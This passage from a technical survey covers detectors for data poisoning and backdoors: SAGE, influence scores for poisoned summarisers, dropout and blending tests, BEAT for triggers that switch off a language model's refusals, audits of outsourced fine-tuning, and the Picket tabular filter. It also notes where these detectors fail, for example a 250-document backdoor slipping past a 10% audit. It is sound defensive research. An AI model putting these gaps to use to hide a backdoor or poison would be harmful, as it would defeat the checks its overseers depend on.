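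score(*x*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(*τ* · sim(*x*, *x*ⱼ)).

Here *g*ⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, sim measures how closely two images' features align, and *τ* controls how much more the nearest images count towards the score. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

With twenty clean images and two poisons, the clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one. Suppose an image is equally similar to both poisons, and less similar, by the same amount, to every clean image. It reaches 0.5 only if *τ* times the difference between the two similarities is at least ln 10, about 2.3, so a vague resemblance to the poisons is not enough.

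Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three attacks that target a chosen image without a trigger, a kind of attack that a detector of victim samples cannot catch. Each attack planted 500 poisoned images with correct labels. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average while removing between 769 and 995 images in total, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. EPIC, a competing defence, also reduced the success rate of one attack to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images.

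Backdoors were harder to filter out. Four backdoor attacks worked on 90–94% of triggered images before filtering and on 13–46% after. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poison in the one attack tested, but this was enough to reduce the attack's success from 30% to 10%.

Finding the first two confirmed poisons is difficult. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had subtle alterations and correct labels. Missed poisons can also undermine detectors that rely on clean reference samples. One such detector uses 100 reference samples, and it performed worse than random guessing when just one of them was poisoned.

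#### Influence scores for text

Summarising has no fixed list of labels, so methods that compare the members of one class don't apply. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, instead look for training examples with an unusually large effect on the model. The attackers they consider don't need a trigger. They alter the summaries in a fine-tuning dataset, for example by reversing the sentiment of the original document or changing a fact.

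The influence of a training pair *z* (a document and its summary) on a trusted pair *v* is

*I*(*z*, *v*) = −∇*L*(*v*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The two gradients, ∇*L*, measure how each pair's loss changes as the parameters change, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. The score is large when *z* pushes the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the loss on *v*. Inverting *H* exactly is infeasible for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, so Thota and Nilizadeh use an approximation. They average each pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents, keep the 20% of pairs with the largest scores, and automatically check these for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and biased descriptions of social groups. They flag any pair that fails at least one check.

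At 10% poisoning, the top fifth contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned pairs, depending on the model and the attack. The content checks examine only the top fifth, so their higher reported recall of 84–94% cannot be a share of all the poisoned pairs. If it is a share of those in the top fifth, the whole procedure caught roughly 60–80% of all the poisoned pairs. When the attackers spread the poisoned pairs evenly across high, medium and low influence, the average reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

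Content checks may also miss new kinds of poison, since each one targets a kind that somebody has already thought of. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned text could survive all eleven data-level defences they tested, so a dataset that passes screening may still be unsafe.

### A finished model without its training data

A defender who receives only a model cannot remove bad training records or find out who supplied them. They can still run the model on inputs they choose, read its activations, and alter its internals. But they cannot easily tell how an unpoisoned model would have behaved, so detectors for this setting need clean inputs or other models for comparison.

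*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) interferes with a finished image classifier by turning on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Developers normally use dropout in training to make models less dependent on any one neuron. *PSBD* runs the same picture through the model three times with dropout on and compares the predictions with the one made without it.

When dropout is switched on, clean images lose many of the features that identify them, and the model's prediction often changes. A trigger affects the network more strongly, so the prediction for an image containing one usually stays the same. With a suitable dropout rate, the predicted class changed in about 80% of runs for clean images but almost never for images with a trigger. The final score measures how much dropout changes the model's confidence, and an unusually small change is suspicious.

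The dropout rate is hard to choose, and the defender doesn't know the attack in advance. A simpler version, based on how much the model's confidence varied across several dropout runs, worked on obvious patches but failed on WaNet, an attack that subtly warps the whole picture. Li and colleagues' experiments also used clean, unlabelled images equal in number to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

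The aim was to find poisoned training records, so the defender also had the dataset. The measurement needs only the model, the clean images and the suspect image. In principle, the recipient of a model could apply it to incoming queries, but it may not work on them even if it works on training records, because a network has many chances to memorise the records it trains on.

Thota and Nilizadeh report that three well-known backdoor detectors, all of which look for triggers, caught less than 4% of their poisoned summarisers. Their alternative gives a verdict on the model as a whole. They noticed that poisoned summarisers rely too heavily on a document's opening sentences, and that small changes there (typing errors, synonyms, a paraphrase) make the model drop those sentences from the summary. Their score is

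(omission rate after the changes − omission rate before) / omission rate before.

Suppose a model normally leaves out the opening sentences 10% of the time. If the changes raise this to 40%, the score is 3, which was the average for clean models. If they raise it to 95%, the score is 8.5, which is typical of a model trained on 10% poisoned data.

With a threshold of 7.5, the test separated every poisoned model from every clean one. That threshold is somewhat suspect, because the method's own rule, the clean average plus two standard deviations, would put it at 6.0, and about one clean model in twenty scored above that. A defender would also need a collection of summarisers known to be clean to set any threshold. But the test only requires running the model, so a customer with such a collection could use it on an online service.

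### Inputs and outputs only

After deployment, an operator or user may want to know whether a particular input carries a trigger. If they can't see inside the model, they can only change the input, send it again, and compare the outputs. How much they learn depends on whether the service returns probabilities or just an answer, and on how many extra queries they can make. They can't learn how the backdoor got there. A data owner testing a suspect model often has the same restricted view, but uses membership inference to find out whether particular data was in the training set, not whether an input carries a trigger.

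STRIP (2019) blends the input with several random clean ones. Blending a clean picture of a dog with pictures of cars, cats and boats should make the model's prediction uncertain, but a strong trigger survives the blending and keeps producing the attacker's label. STRIP therefore measures the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, and treats low entropy after blending as a warning sign. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.28, while 0.97 and three values of 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.17.

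STRIP needs the model's output probabilities, which many services don't provide, and a trigger that still works after the input is blended with others. Wang and colleagues found that audio triggers often don't. STRIP achieved an AUROC of 99.97% against a simple added tone, but only 76.23% against TrojanRoom, whose trigger is the echo of a particular room.

The STEP detector uses only labels and tests for two opposite abnormalities. The first, which STRIP also looks for, is a prediction that stays the same when the input has been altered enough that it should change. The second is a prediction that changes when noise is added or the echo is changed, which shouldn't affect the word a clean model recognises. These alterations may destroy a delicate trigger, and the prediction then reverts to the correct answer.

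For each recording, STEP does the following.

- It mixes the recording with random clean speech at three strengths, five times each, and notes how often the label changes.
- It applies eleven mild distortions, such as noise, echo and a change of speed, and notes which of them change the label.
- It compares each set of results with those from clean reference recordings and produces two anomaly scores.
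- It combines the scores, giving more weight to whichever varies less on clean recordings, and flags the input if the total passes a threshold.

The weight on the mixing score is (1/*σ*²ₘ) / (1/*σ*²ₘ + 1/*σ*²_d), where *σ*²ₘ and *σ*²_d are the variances of the mixing and distortion scores on clean recordings. If those variances were 0.01 and 0.04, the mixing score would get 80% of the weight. The threshold also comes from clean recordings, so the defender never needs an example of an attack. Each check takes 27 queries, including the original.

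STEP averaged an AUROC of 97.92% across seven attacks on a speaker-recognition model and scored 95.67% on TrojanRoom. Its AUROC dropped to about 92% when Wang and colleagues changed both the model type and the task. Their attacks poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need, and weaker poisoning might produce triggers that behave differently.

STEP's average equal error rate was 4.54%, meaning that it missed 4.54% of triggered inputs and flagged 4.54% of clean ones at the threshold where the two rates are equal. If one recording in a thousand carried a trigger, about 98% of STEP's alarms would be false. That might be tolerable if an alarm only led a bank to ask for a second form of identification, but not if it locked the customer out.

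The comparison methods show that a detector designed for one kind of data can work poorly on another. SCALE-UP, designed for images, multiplies the input's values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On the speech models it did no better than chance, because those models first adjust every recording to a standard level, which cancels the multiplication. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a system without that adjustment, its AUROC rose above 98%.

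Language models raise a further problem because they have no fixed label whose changes a detector could count. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) deals with backdoors that make a model abandon its safety training when a trigger appears. Its detector, BEAT, uses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model normally refuses. BEAT joins each incoming input to the probe and compares the model's responses with its responses to the probe alone. An ordinary input makes little difference, but an input containing the trigger makes the model much less likely to refuse, and BEAT flags it. The comparison requires repeated queries because the model's responses vary from one attempt to the next.

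BEAT's average AUROC exceeded 99.6% in tests with eight attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. It also exceeded 96% on popular jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get a model to break its rules without any poisoning. However, BEAT can detect only backdoors that change how the model answers the probe, so it could miss one that makes the model write insecure code or switch from English to German.

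### When someone else does the training

A client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model may have the original dataset but see almost nothing of the training. The provider could add poisoned samples, skip some of the work, or edit the parameters afterwards.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose spot checks of the training run in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the provider stores the values at the edges of each block and sends the client cryptographic hashes of them, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone changed the stored values. Afterwards the client picks some blocks at random, and a protected area of the provider's hardware recomputes them and checks the results without revealing the model's parameters to the client.

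Suppose the provider has tampered with *k* blocks and the client checks a share *p* of all the relevant blocks. Any one bad block escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Jin and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which an attacker used 1,401 poisoned samples. At about 64 samples to a block, these fill at least 22 blocks. If the client checks 10% of the blocks where data enter the model, the chance of finding at least one bad block is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

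| Affected blocks | Chance that checking 10% finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

The formula treats each check as independent, but the client never picks the same block twice, which helps slightly. With 1,000 relevant blocks, the exact figure for 22 bad ones is 90.4% rather than 90.2%.

The result depends much more on how many samples the attacker needs. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. With 64 samples to a block, 250 would fit into four blocks, and the same audit would miss them about two times in three. The client would have to check about 44% of the blocks to have a 90% chance of catching them.

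The provider must also commit to its hashes before it can guess which blocks the client will choose. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend checking blocks only after training has finished, since a provider who sees early checks could learn to tamper elsewhere. Recording everything slowed training by 11–36% for the two language models they tested and took up at least 131 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, so a provider would have to agree to the recording in the contract.

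A successful audit shows that the provider used the agreed data in the agreed way. If the client's dataset already contained poison, honest training would reproduce the backdoor, and every block would pass the audit.

### From view to detector

The table lists the main detectors for each view. Training-set methods look for poisoned samples and most input–output methods look for triggered inputs, so a defender who can observe both the training set and the model's inputs and outputs may have reason to use both kinds.

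| What the defender has | Usable detector | Extra resource | What it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set and control of training | Telltale or HARVEY | Computing time for at least one extra training run | Poisoned samples that plant a backdoor |
| The same, after an investigation | SAGE | A few confirmed poisons and clean samples from every class | Poisoned samples resembling the confirmed ones |
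| Fine-tuning data and the model's gradients | Influence scores with content checks | About 1,000 clean documents | Influential text of a kind the checks cover |
| A finished model, including its internals | Dropout test (PSBD) | Clean, unlabelled samples | Records that carry a trigger |
| A finished summariser that the defender can run | Sensitivity to changed opening sentences | Summarisers known to be clean | A poisoned model, without identifying the records |
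| Inputs and output probabilities | STRIP | Clean samples to blend in; repeated queries | Inputs with triggers that survive blending |
| Inputs and labels only | STEP, for audio | Clean recordings; 27 queries per input | Inputs with stubborn or fragile triggers |
| Prompts and a language model's answers | BEAT | A request the model normally refuses; repeated queries | Inputs that switch off refusals |
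| Hashes from an outsourced training run | Random audit (AFTUNE) | A cooperative provider with protected hardware | Departures from the agreed data or procedure |

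## Screening training records by reconstruction loss

Picket's training-time filter is for a trainer who has the whole training table and suspects that part of it is bad. It measures how badly a separate network, PicketNet, predicts each record's attributes from one another, without using the label. Telltale and HARVEY, described above, instead measure how badly a classifier predicts the label. Picket does not need any records to be marked as clean or corrupt beforehand.

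The procedure has five steps.

1. Train PicketNet for a while on the whole table, including the bad records.
2. Keep training, and note the reconstruction loss of every attribute in every record.
3. Combine each record's losses into a single score.
4. Remove the records whose scores are unusually high or unusually low.
5. Train PicketNet on the remaining records until it stops improving.

The trainer then trains the classifier on the same remaining records. The filter does not depend on the classifier, so the trainer can use any type of classifier. The trained PicketNet also helps detect victim samples after deployment.

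### How PicketNet predicts a hidden value

PicketNet is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it works on the cells of a row instead of the words of a sentence. It hides each attribute in turn and predicts it.

PicketNet first turns every cell into a vector, a list of 64 numbers by default. For a category such as job title, it learns one vector per title. For a number, it puts the value in one position of the vector and zeros in the rest. For a short text, it combines the vectors of the individual words. Each column also has its own vector, the same in every row, which identifies the attribute to the network.

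The network then mixes information between cells by a method called attention. It computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a content vector *v* for each attribute. The output for attribute *i* is a weighted sum of the content vectors, Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, with weights

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vectors. An attribute whose key matches the query closely gets a large weight. Suppose age is hidden, and *q*·*k*/√*d* is 2 for schooling and 1 for hours of work. If we ignore the hidden cell itself, schooling gets a weight of *e*² / (*e*² + *e*) ≈ 0.73 and hours gets 0.27.

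PicketNet does this in two parallel streams. In the value stream, the queries and keys come from the cells' contents, so the weights can depend on the particular values. In the schema stream, they come from the columns' vectors, so the weights are the same for every row, which suits general patterns such as the dependence of income on schooling. The schema stream's query is also available when the cell is hidden. Both streams take their content vectors from the cells. The network adds the two streams' outputs and passes the sum to the next of its six layers.

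Liu and colleagues tested whether the second stream improved detection by removing one stream at a time and widening the other to keep the number of parameters the same. Two streams detected corrupted records better than either alone on the census table and on Marketing, a survey of household incomes. On Wine, a table of chemical measurements, the value stream alone did just as well.

For a numerical attribute, the loss is the squared error. Liu and colleagues first rescaled each numerical column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an error of 3 means three standard deviations. For a category or a text, PicketNet compares its output with the vector of the true value and with those of four other values drawn at random from the same column. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities become probabilities:

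*p* = exp(*s*₀) / (exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₄)), and the loss is −log *p*.

Here *s*₀ is the similarity to the true value and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the similarities to the alternatives. If *s*₀ is 0.8 and the others are 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.3, then *p* is about 0.38 and the loss about 0.97. If the recorded value is instead the one with similarity −0.3, *p* drops to about 0.13 and the loss rises to about 2.07.

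The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so this formula keeps the loss between about 0.43 and 3.42. Squared error has no upper limit. In a table with both numeric and categorical columns, one absurd number can therefore raise a record's score far more than several wrong categories.

### The two-sided filter

An epoch is one pass through the training data. By default, PicketNet trains for 50 epochs before the filter pays any attention to the losses, then trains for another 20 while the filter records them. For each record, it averages the losses of each attribute over those 20 epochs. The score of a record *x* with *T* attributes is

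Score(*x*) = Σᵢ Lossᵢ(*x*) / Medianᵢ,

where *i* runs from 1 to *T* and Medianᵢ is the median loss of attribute *i* over the whole table. The filter removes *x* if the score is below a low threshold or above a high one.

Suppose a table has three attributes with median losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the thresholds are 1.5 and 6. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Record | Losses | Losses divided by medians | Score | Result |
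|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.5 | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | Removed, too high |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | Removed, too low |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1.8 | 3.8 | Kept |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 5, 1, 1 | 7 | Removed, too high |

Records 3 and 4 show why the filter divides by the medians. Each record's losses add up to 1.3, so a plain sum could not separate them. But the third attribute is hard to predict in most records, so a loss of 0.9 there is unremarkable, while a loss of 0.5 on the first attribute is five times the usual loss.

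The median is safer than the mean because a few extreme losses barely change it. The mistyped 400 hours in the earlier example had a squared error of 127,449. In a table of 1,000 records, that one cell would add about 127 to the column's mean loss. Dividing by the mean would make almost every other error in the column look negligible.

### Why errors score high and poison scores low

Random errors usually break the relationships between attributes, as the mistyped hours did. Systematic errors, such as adding the same amount to many cells, can break them too.

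Poisoned records behaved differently in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their explanation comes from a 2018 paper by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, which observed that effective poison tends to be concentrated in a few places and to look normal. Suppose an attacker adds 200 nearly identical records to a table of 800 genuine ones. In every epoch, the network trains on essentially the same combination of values 200 times, whereas most genuine combinations appear once or a few times. It learns the repeated combination quickly, and the reconstruction loss for the poisoned records falls below that for genuine ones.

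A filter that removed only records with high scores would therefore keep this kind of poison and might even rank it as the most trustworthy part of the table. The low threshold catches it, but genuine data can be repetitive too. A shop's sales table might contain thousands of almost identical orders for its most popular product, and a low score alone wouldn't distinguish them from poison.

The timing of the measurement also matters. PicketNet typically needs between 100 and 500 epochs to converge (the point where further training brings little improvement), so the default filter acts shortly or well before then. Liu and colleagues found that early filtering worked better than filtering after convergence on poisoned Wine data, census records with systematic errors and Marketing records with random errors. A network that trains for longer can start to memorise individual records, including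 bad ones, whose losses then become more like those of clean records.

Telltale uses only the losses recorded after the classifier stops improving, whereas Picket uses losses from early in training. The two results are compatible because Telltale measures how a loss fluctuates over time and Picket measures how large it is.

### Setting the thresholds

For a trainer with clean reference samples, Liu and colleagues give 5% as an example limit on the false positive rate, and say that the samples need only be relatively clean. With 1,000 such records, the trainer could set the low threshold just above the 25 lowest scores and the high threshold just below the 25 highest. The trainer has to decide how to divide the 5% between the two ends, and one who mainly fears poisoning might allow more false alarms at the low end.

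Without reference samples, the trainer can plot a histogram of the scores and set thresholds to exclude any that look out of place. Poison may show up as a separate peak at the low end, and gross errors as a long, thin tail at the high end. *Data Validation and Selection for Modern Machine Learning* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the Picket study, reports thresholds chosen this way. For poisoned versions of Wine, the low threshold was 7, 8 or 10, depending on the type of classifier the attack targeted. For HTRU2, a table of measurements of possible pulsars (rapidly spinning stars), it was 14, 15 or 16. The high threshold was always 100.

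These figures are hard to guess in advance. HTRU2 has eight attributes, so a record whose losses all equal the medians would score exactly 8 and be removed. Most clean records presumably score much higher, because although many squared errors are small, a few are many times the median and push up the total. A trainer can't simply copy thresholds from another table, or assume that a score equal to the number of attributes is normal.

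Reading a histogram is also easier for a researcher who planted the poison and knows it makes up a fifth of the table. If only one record in a thousand were poisoned, there might be no visible peak to cut off.

### Results with a fifth of the records corrupted

Liu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the records in most of their tests. At the medium setting, they altered 30% of the cells in each corrupted record. For numerical cells, random noise had a standard deviation of 3 on the rescaled values, and systematic noise shifted the value by a fixed 3. They replaced categorical values either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on another attribute. For poisoning, they used an attack that repeatedly adjusts the poisoned records to increase the trained model's error.

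The Picket paper compares its method with three others that need no labels. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats records that quickly end up alone as unusual. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. A robust variational autoencoder (RVAE) compresses and rebuilds each record while trying to limit the influence of bad ones. The RVAE had about 973,000 parameters, against 383,000 for PicketNet, so Picket's advantage didn't come from a bigger network.

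The next table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each detector trained on half of a dataset and scored the other half. "Common errors" are the typing errors, changes of unit and disguised missing values mentioned earlier. Restaurant contains restaurant listings with short texts, and Food is the only dataset here with errors that arose naturally.

| Table and corruption | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | RVAE | Picket |
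|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, poison aimed at logistic regression | 0.976 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.978 |
| Census, systematic noise | 0.805 | 0.822 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| Marketing, random noise | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Restaurant, random noise | 0.481 | 0.443 | 0.699 | 0.928 |
| Restaurant, common errors | 0.551 | 0.512 | 0.456 | 0.898 |
| Food, natural errors | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.518 | 0.551 |

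Picket's main strength is consistency across different kinds of table. It was far ahead on Restaurant, where the other methods handle text poorly, but the much simpler isolation forest was almost as good on poisoned Wine data. The RVAE was slightly better than Picket on Marketing with random noise, although Liu describes Picket as the best method on every combination in this test.

AUROC measures only how well records are ranked, but a trainer also has to choose thresholds and wants an accurate classifier. Liu and colleagues therefore filtered the two poisoned tables using thresholds from the histograms, trained classifiers on the remaining records, and measured the classifiers' accuracy on clean test records.

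| Table and classifier | Poisoned, unfiltered | Poisoned, filtered | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.6846 | 0.7500 | 0.7551 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.6561 | 0.7133 | 0.7204 |
| HTRU2, logistic regression | 0.8810 | 0.9344 | 0.9435 |
| HTRU2, neural network | 0.8720 | 0.9207 | 0.9207 |

For logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted attributes, poisoning lowered accuracy on Wine by 7.05 percentage points, and filtering recovered 6.54 of them, about 93% of the drop. On HTRU2, filtering recovered about 85% of the drop. These results are the best evidence for the filter, because attacks on overall accuracy create no victim samples and Picket's inference-time detector cannot catch them.

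A cruder rule, under which each method removed the 20% of records it considered most suspicious, worked less well in a separate test. With Picket, logistic regression on HTRU2 reached 0.9067, compared with 0.8799 unfiltered and 0.9396 on clean data, so filtering recovered only 45% of the drop caused by poisoning. The other methods did worse, with the isolation forest reaching 0.8884 and the one-class SVM 0.9015. Even a perfect estimate of the amount of poison isn't enough, because if a trainer removes exactly as many records as an attacker has poisoned, every clean record removed by mistake leaves a poisoned one behind.

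Filtering helped less against ordinary errors, which many classifiers tolerate. It did help on Wine, where heavy random noise lowered logistic regression's score from 0.7457 to 0.6861 and removing 20% of the records with Picket raised it to 0.7418. But with medium random noise on the census, Restaurant and Titanic tables, neural networks were slightly more accurate without the filter. Liu and colleagues suggest that a little random noise can help by discouraging a network from memorising its training data.

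### Limits of the evidence

Picket performed poorly on Food, a dataset of 3,000 records in which people had checked which records were wrong. Errors appear in 30.3% of the records, and Picket's AUROC of 0.551 means that it ranked them only slightly better than chance. Liu explains that the errors are slight and hard to detect, and that they barely affect the classifiers trained on them. This explanation is only partly convincing. For logistic regression, accuracy was 0.7163 on the clean version, 0.6868 with the errors and 0.6978 after filtering, so the errors did some harm and the filter undid about a third of it. With an SVM classifier, the errors did no harm, but filtering reduced accuracy from 0.7108 to 0.6794. A trainer whose table contains mostly small, natural errors may therefore lose more from discarding records than they gain from the cleaning.

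The method also relies on attributes being related. Liu and colleagues tested this with artificial tables of ten attributes generated from varying numbers of underlying factors. Picket detected errors better when there were few factors, which made the attributes largely redundant, while the number of factors hardly affected the other methods' performance. If the attributes were independent, the rest of the row would not help predict a hidden value, and PicketNet could do little better than predict the attribute's average.

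Picket assumes that less than half of the table is corrupt, because its network and medians have to reflect normal records, and beyond one half they may reflect the corruption instead. In the experiments, between 5% and 30% of records were corrupted, well below this limit. Some later detectors make a stronger assumption. *Investigating Mask-aware Prototype Learning for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, also hides parts of records and reconstructs them, but it trains only on records known to be normal, which a trainer with a suspicious table may not have.

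The evidence on poisoning is narrow. It comes from Wine and HTRU2, both purely numerical, because the attack works only on numbers. The attack was also so slow to compute that Liu and colleagues used a neural network with a single hidden layer of ten units as the target. They did not test backdoors. The smallest share of poison they tried, 5%, is a hundred times the 0.05% that the Narcissus attack needed on images, and a small amount of poison gives PicketNet little repetition to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that classifiers sometimes have higher losses on poisoned samples than on clean ones. This is less of a problem for a two-sided filter, which can remove high scores as well. Poison with ordinary scores would still pass, and an attacker who knows about the filter has good reason to aim for such scores.

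PicketNet can also miss wrong labels, because it reconstructs only the attributes that the classifier uses as input. Changing only a record's label therefore leaves its score unchanged. In the antivirus attack, the poisoned files had almost the same features as the targeted file but the wrong label. A hundred such near-copies might be repetitive enough to score unusually low, but five probably would not.

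Training PicketNet on a table of ordinary size takes a modest amount of computation. On one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, it took about 33 minutes for Wine and 2 hours 18 minutes for the census table. Because every attribute attends to every other, training time grows roughly with the square of the number of columns. For wide tables, Liu and colleagues suggest splitting the columns into related groups and training a separate PicketNet on each. They split a table with 36 attributes into three groups of 12 and got an AUROC of 0.958 for random noise and 0.797 for systematic noise. However, they already knew how the columns in that table depended on one another, and someone working with an unfamiliar table would have to estimate those dependencies first.

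### Which clean records the filter removes

A record can have a high reconstruction loss simply because the person it describes is unusual. If the filter removes many such records, the classifier will have less data on small groups and may perform worse on them.

To measure this, Liu and colleagues used the share of a group's clean records that survives the filter. If *N* clean records belong to group *G* and the filter keeps *K* of them, the share is

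*γ*(*G*) = *K* / *N*.

The fairness gap is *γ*(minority) − *γ*(majority), so a negative gap means that the filter removes clean minority records more often than clean majority records. For each sensitive attribute, the majority group took in the most common values until it covered more than 80% of the records, and the remaining values formed the minority. Then 20% of the records were corrupted, and the filter removed 20%.

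The largest gap was for the language attribute in Marketing, at −0.374 with random noise and −0.479 with systematic noise. With a gap of −0.374, a filter that kept 90% of the majority's clean records would keep about 53% of the minority's.

| Attribute | Noise | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | RVAE | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, language | Random | −0.563 | −0.474 | −0.075 | −0.374 |
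| Marketing, language | Systematic | −0.598 | −0.540 | −0.156 | −0.479 |
| Marketing, marital status | Random | −0.047 | −0.082 | −0.020 | −0.140 |
| Census, marital status | Systematic | −0.316 | −0.069 | 0.003 | −0.252 |
| Census, race | Random | −0.445 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.052 |

Liu says that Picket's gap was below 0.05 for most attributes and acknowledges a risk of unfairness for some of the others. The figures are slightly less favourable. Across twelve attributes and two kinds of noise, the gap was smaller than 0.05 in either direction in 12 of the 24 cases.

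Errors can be detected without gaps this large. On Marketing with random noise, the RVAE detected corrupted records about as well as Picket did, and its gap for language was a fifth the size of Picket's. PicketNet probably has trouble with rare values because it has few examples to learn their vectors from, and a rare value can also worsen its predictions for the rest of the row.

A limit on the overall false positive rate does not prevent this. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the clean records, and the filter removes 23% of its records but only 3% of the majority's. The overall rate is 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%, the level Liu and colleagues give as an example. A trainer would notice the difference only by calculating the rate for each group, which requires enough clean reference samples from the smaller groups.

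## Creating victim samples and training the detector

After filtering, the trainer has a cleaner table, a classifier trained on it, and a PicketNet that has learned what normal rows look like. The next step is to detect victim samples among the queries that arrive after deployment. The trainer will rarely have past victim samples to train a detector on, because identifying one requires noticing that the classifier made an error, recovering the clean version of the input, and running the classifier on that as well, to rule out an error it would have made anyway.

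Liu and colleagues create victim samples by deliberately damaging labelled records they already have and checking when the damage changes the classifier's prediction. This requires no labels beyond those in the training table.

### Making the samples

The procedure for one class, *y*, is as follows.

1. Run the finished classifier on the records that survived the filter, and keep those of class *y* that it gets right.
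2. Pick one of these records at random and call it *x\**.
3. Add artificial noise to it to make *x*, and run the classifier on *x*.
4. If the prediction is still *y*, store *x* as noisy but harmless. If it has changed, store *x* as a victim sample.
5. Repeat until there are enough of both, then move on to the next class.

Every record chosen in the second step satisfies *f*(*x\**) = *y*, so any change in the prediction is from right to wrong. The stored victim samples therefore meet the full definition, not only the looser test *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x\**). The procedure assumes that the surviving records are clean and correctly labelled. If the filter missed a corrupted record, the *x\** taken from it is not clean.

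Each class has its own detector, which trains on equal numbers of clean and harmless noisy records, and on as many victim samples as those two groups combined. If the classifier gets 1,000 records of a class right, the numbers are:

| Group | Examples | What the detector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records, classified correctly | 1,000 | Release the prediction |
| Noisy records, still classified correctly | 1,000 | Release the prediction |
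| Victim samples | 2,000 | Flag the query |

The harmless noisy records in the middle row cover cases like point C, the star that moved from 12 to 7 without crossing the boundary at 5. Without them, a detector could do well by flagging every corrupted record. With them included, that strategy produces false positives.

If the noise changes one prediction in ten, the trainer needs about 20,000 noisy copies to collect 2,000 victim samples, and will throw away most of the 18,000 harmless ones. Each clean record yields two victim samples on average, but records near the decision boundary yield far more than the rest because a small change can move them across it. Those records are also the most at risk in deployment. The drawback is that the detector is trained on few examples of records deep inside a class, whose predictions only severe damage could change.

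A rare class causes a different problem because its detector has few examples to train on. If the classifier correctly classifies only 50 records from that class, the same proportions give the detector 200 examples. The published experiments largely avoid this problem because Liu discarded records from the larger class whenever it made up more than 70% of a table.

Half of the detector's training examples are victim samples, so its output is too high when victim samples are rarer among real queries. Suppose it gives a query a 90% probability of being a victim sample, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real queries are victim samples, the prior odds are 1 to 99 rather than 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are roughly 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The detector can still rank queries by suspicion, but a trainer should not read its output as the probability that a particular query is a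 victim sample.

Another possible weakness is that both the classifier and PicketNet have already trained on the clean records used here. Models tend to do better on records they have seen, so the losses for these records may be lower than those for new clean queries, which would make some of the new queries look suspicious. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on records held back from training, so the detectors' scores already include any harm from this. A trainer could avoid the problem by making the artificial samples from held-back records too, but would then have fewer records to train the classifier.

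### Choosing the noise

Ideally, the artificial noise would match whatever corrupts real queries. The trainer can't know that in advance, so Liu and colleagues use a mixture of several strengths of random noise and simple adversarial perturbations. They hope that a detector trained on this mixture will learn an approximate boundary between good queries and victim samples that also holds for other kinds of damage.

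Random noise changes some of a record's cells without regard to the classifier. Weak noise mostly produces victim samples close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the reconstruction losses may look almost normal. Strong noise produces victim samples with large losses, but also many damaged records that the classifier still labels correctly. Training the detector on a single noise strength would cover only part of this range.

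An adversarial perturbation is much smaller but carefully aimed. The best-known simple method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every numerical attribute by the same small amount *ε*, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss:

*x* = *x\** + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x\**)).

These small changes add up. Suppose a logistic regression has eleven attributes, as in the Wine table, each with a weight of 0.3 or −0.3 (invented values). Moving every attribute by 0.2 standard deviations in the harmful direction changes the weighted sum by 11 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 62% to 46% and change the prediction. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the sum would typically move by only about 0.2. In either case, none of the eleven values would look odd on its own.

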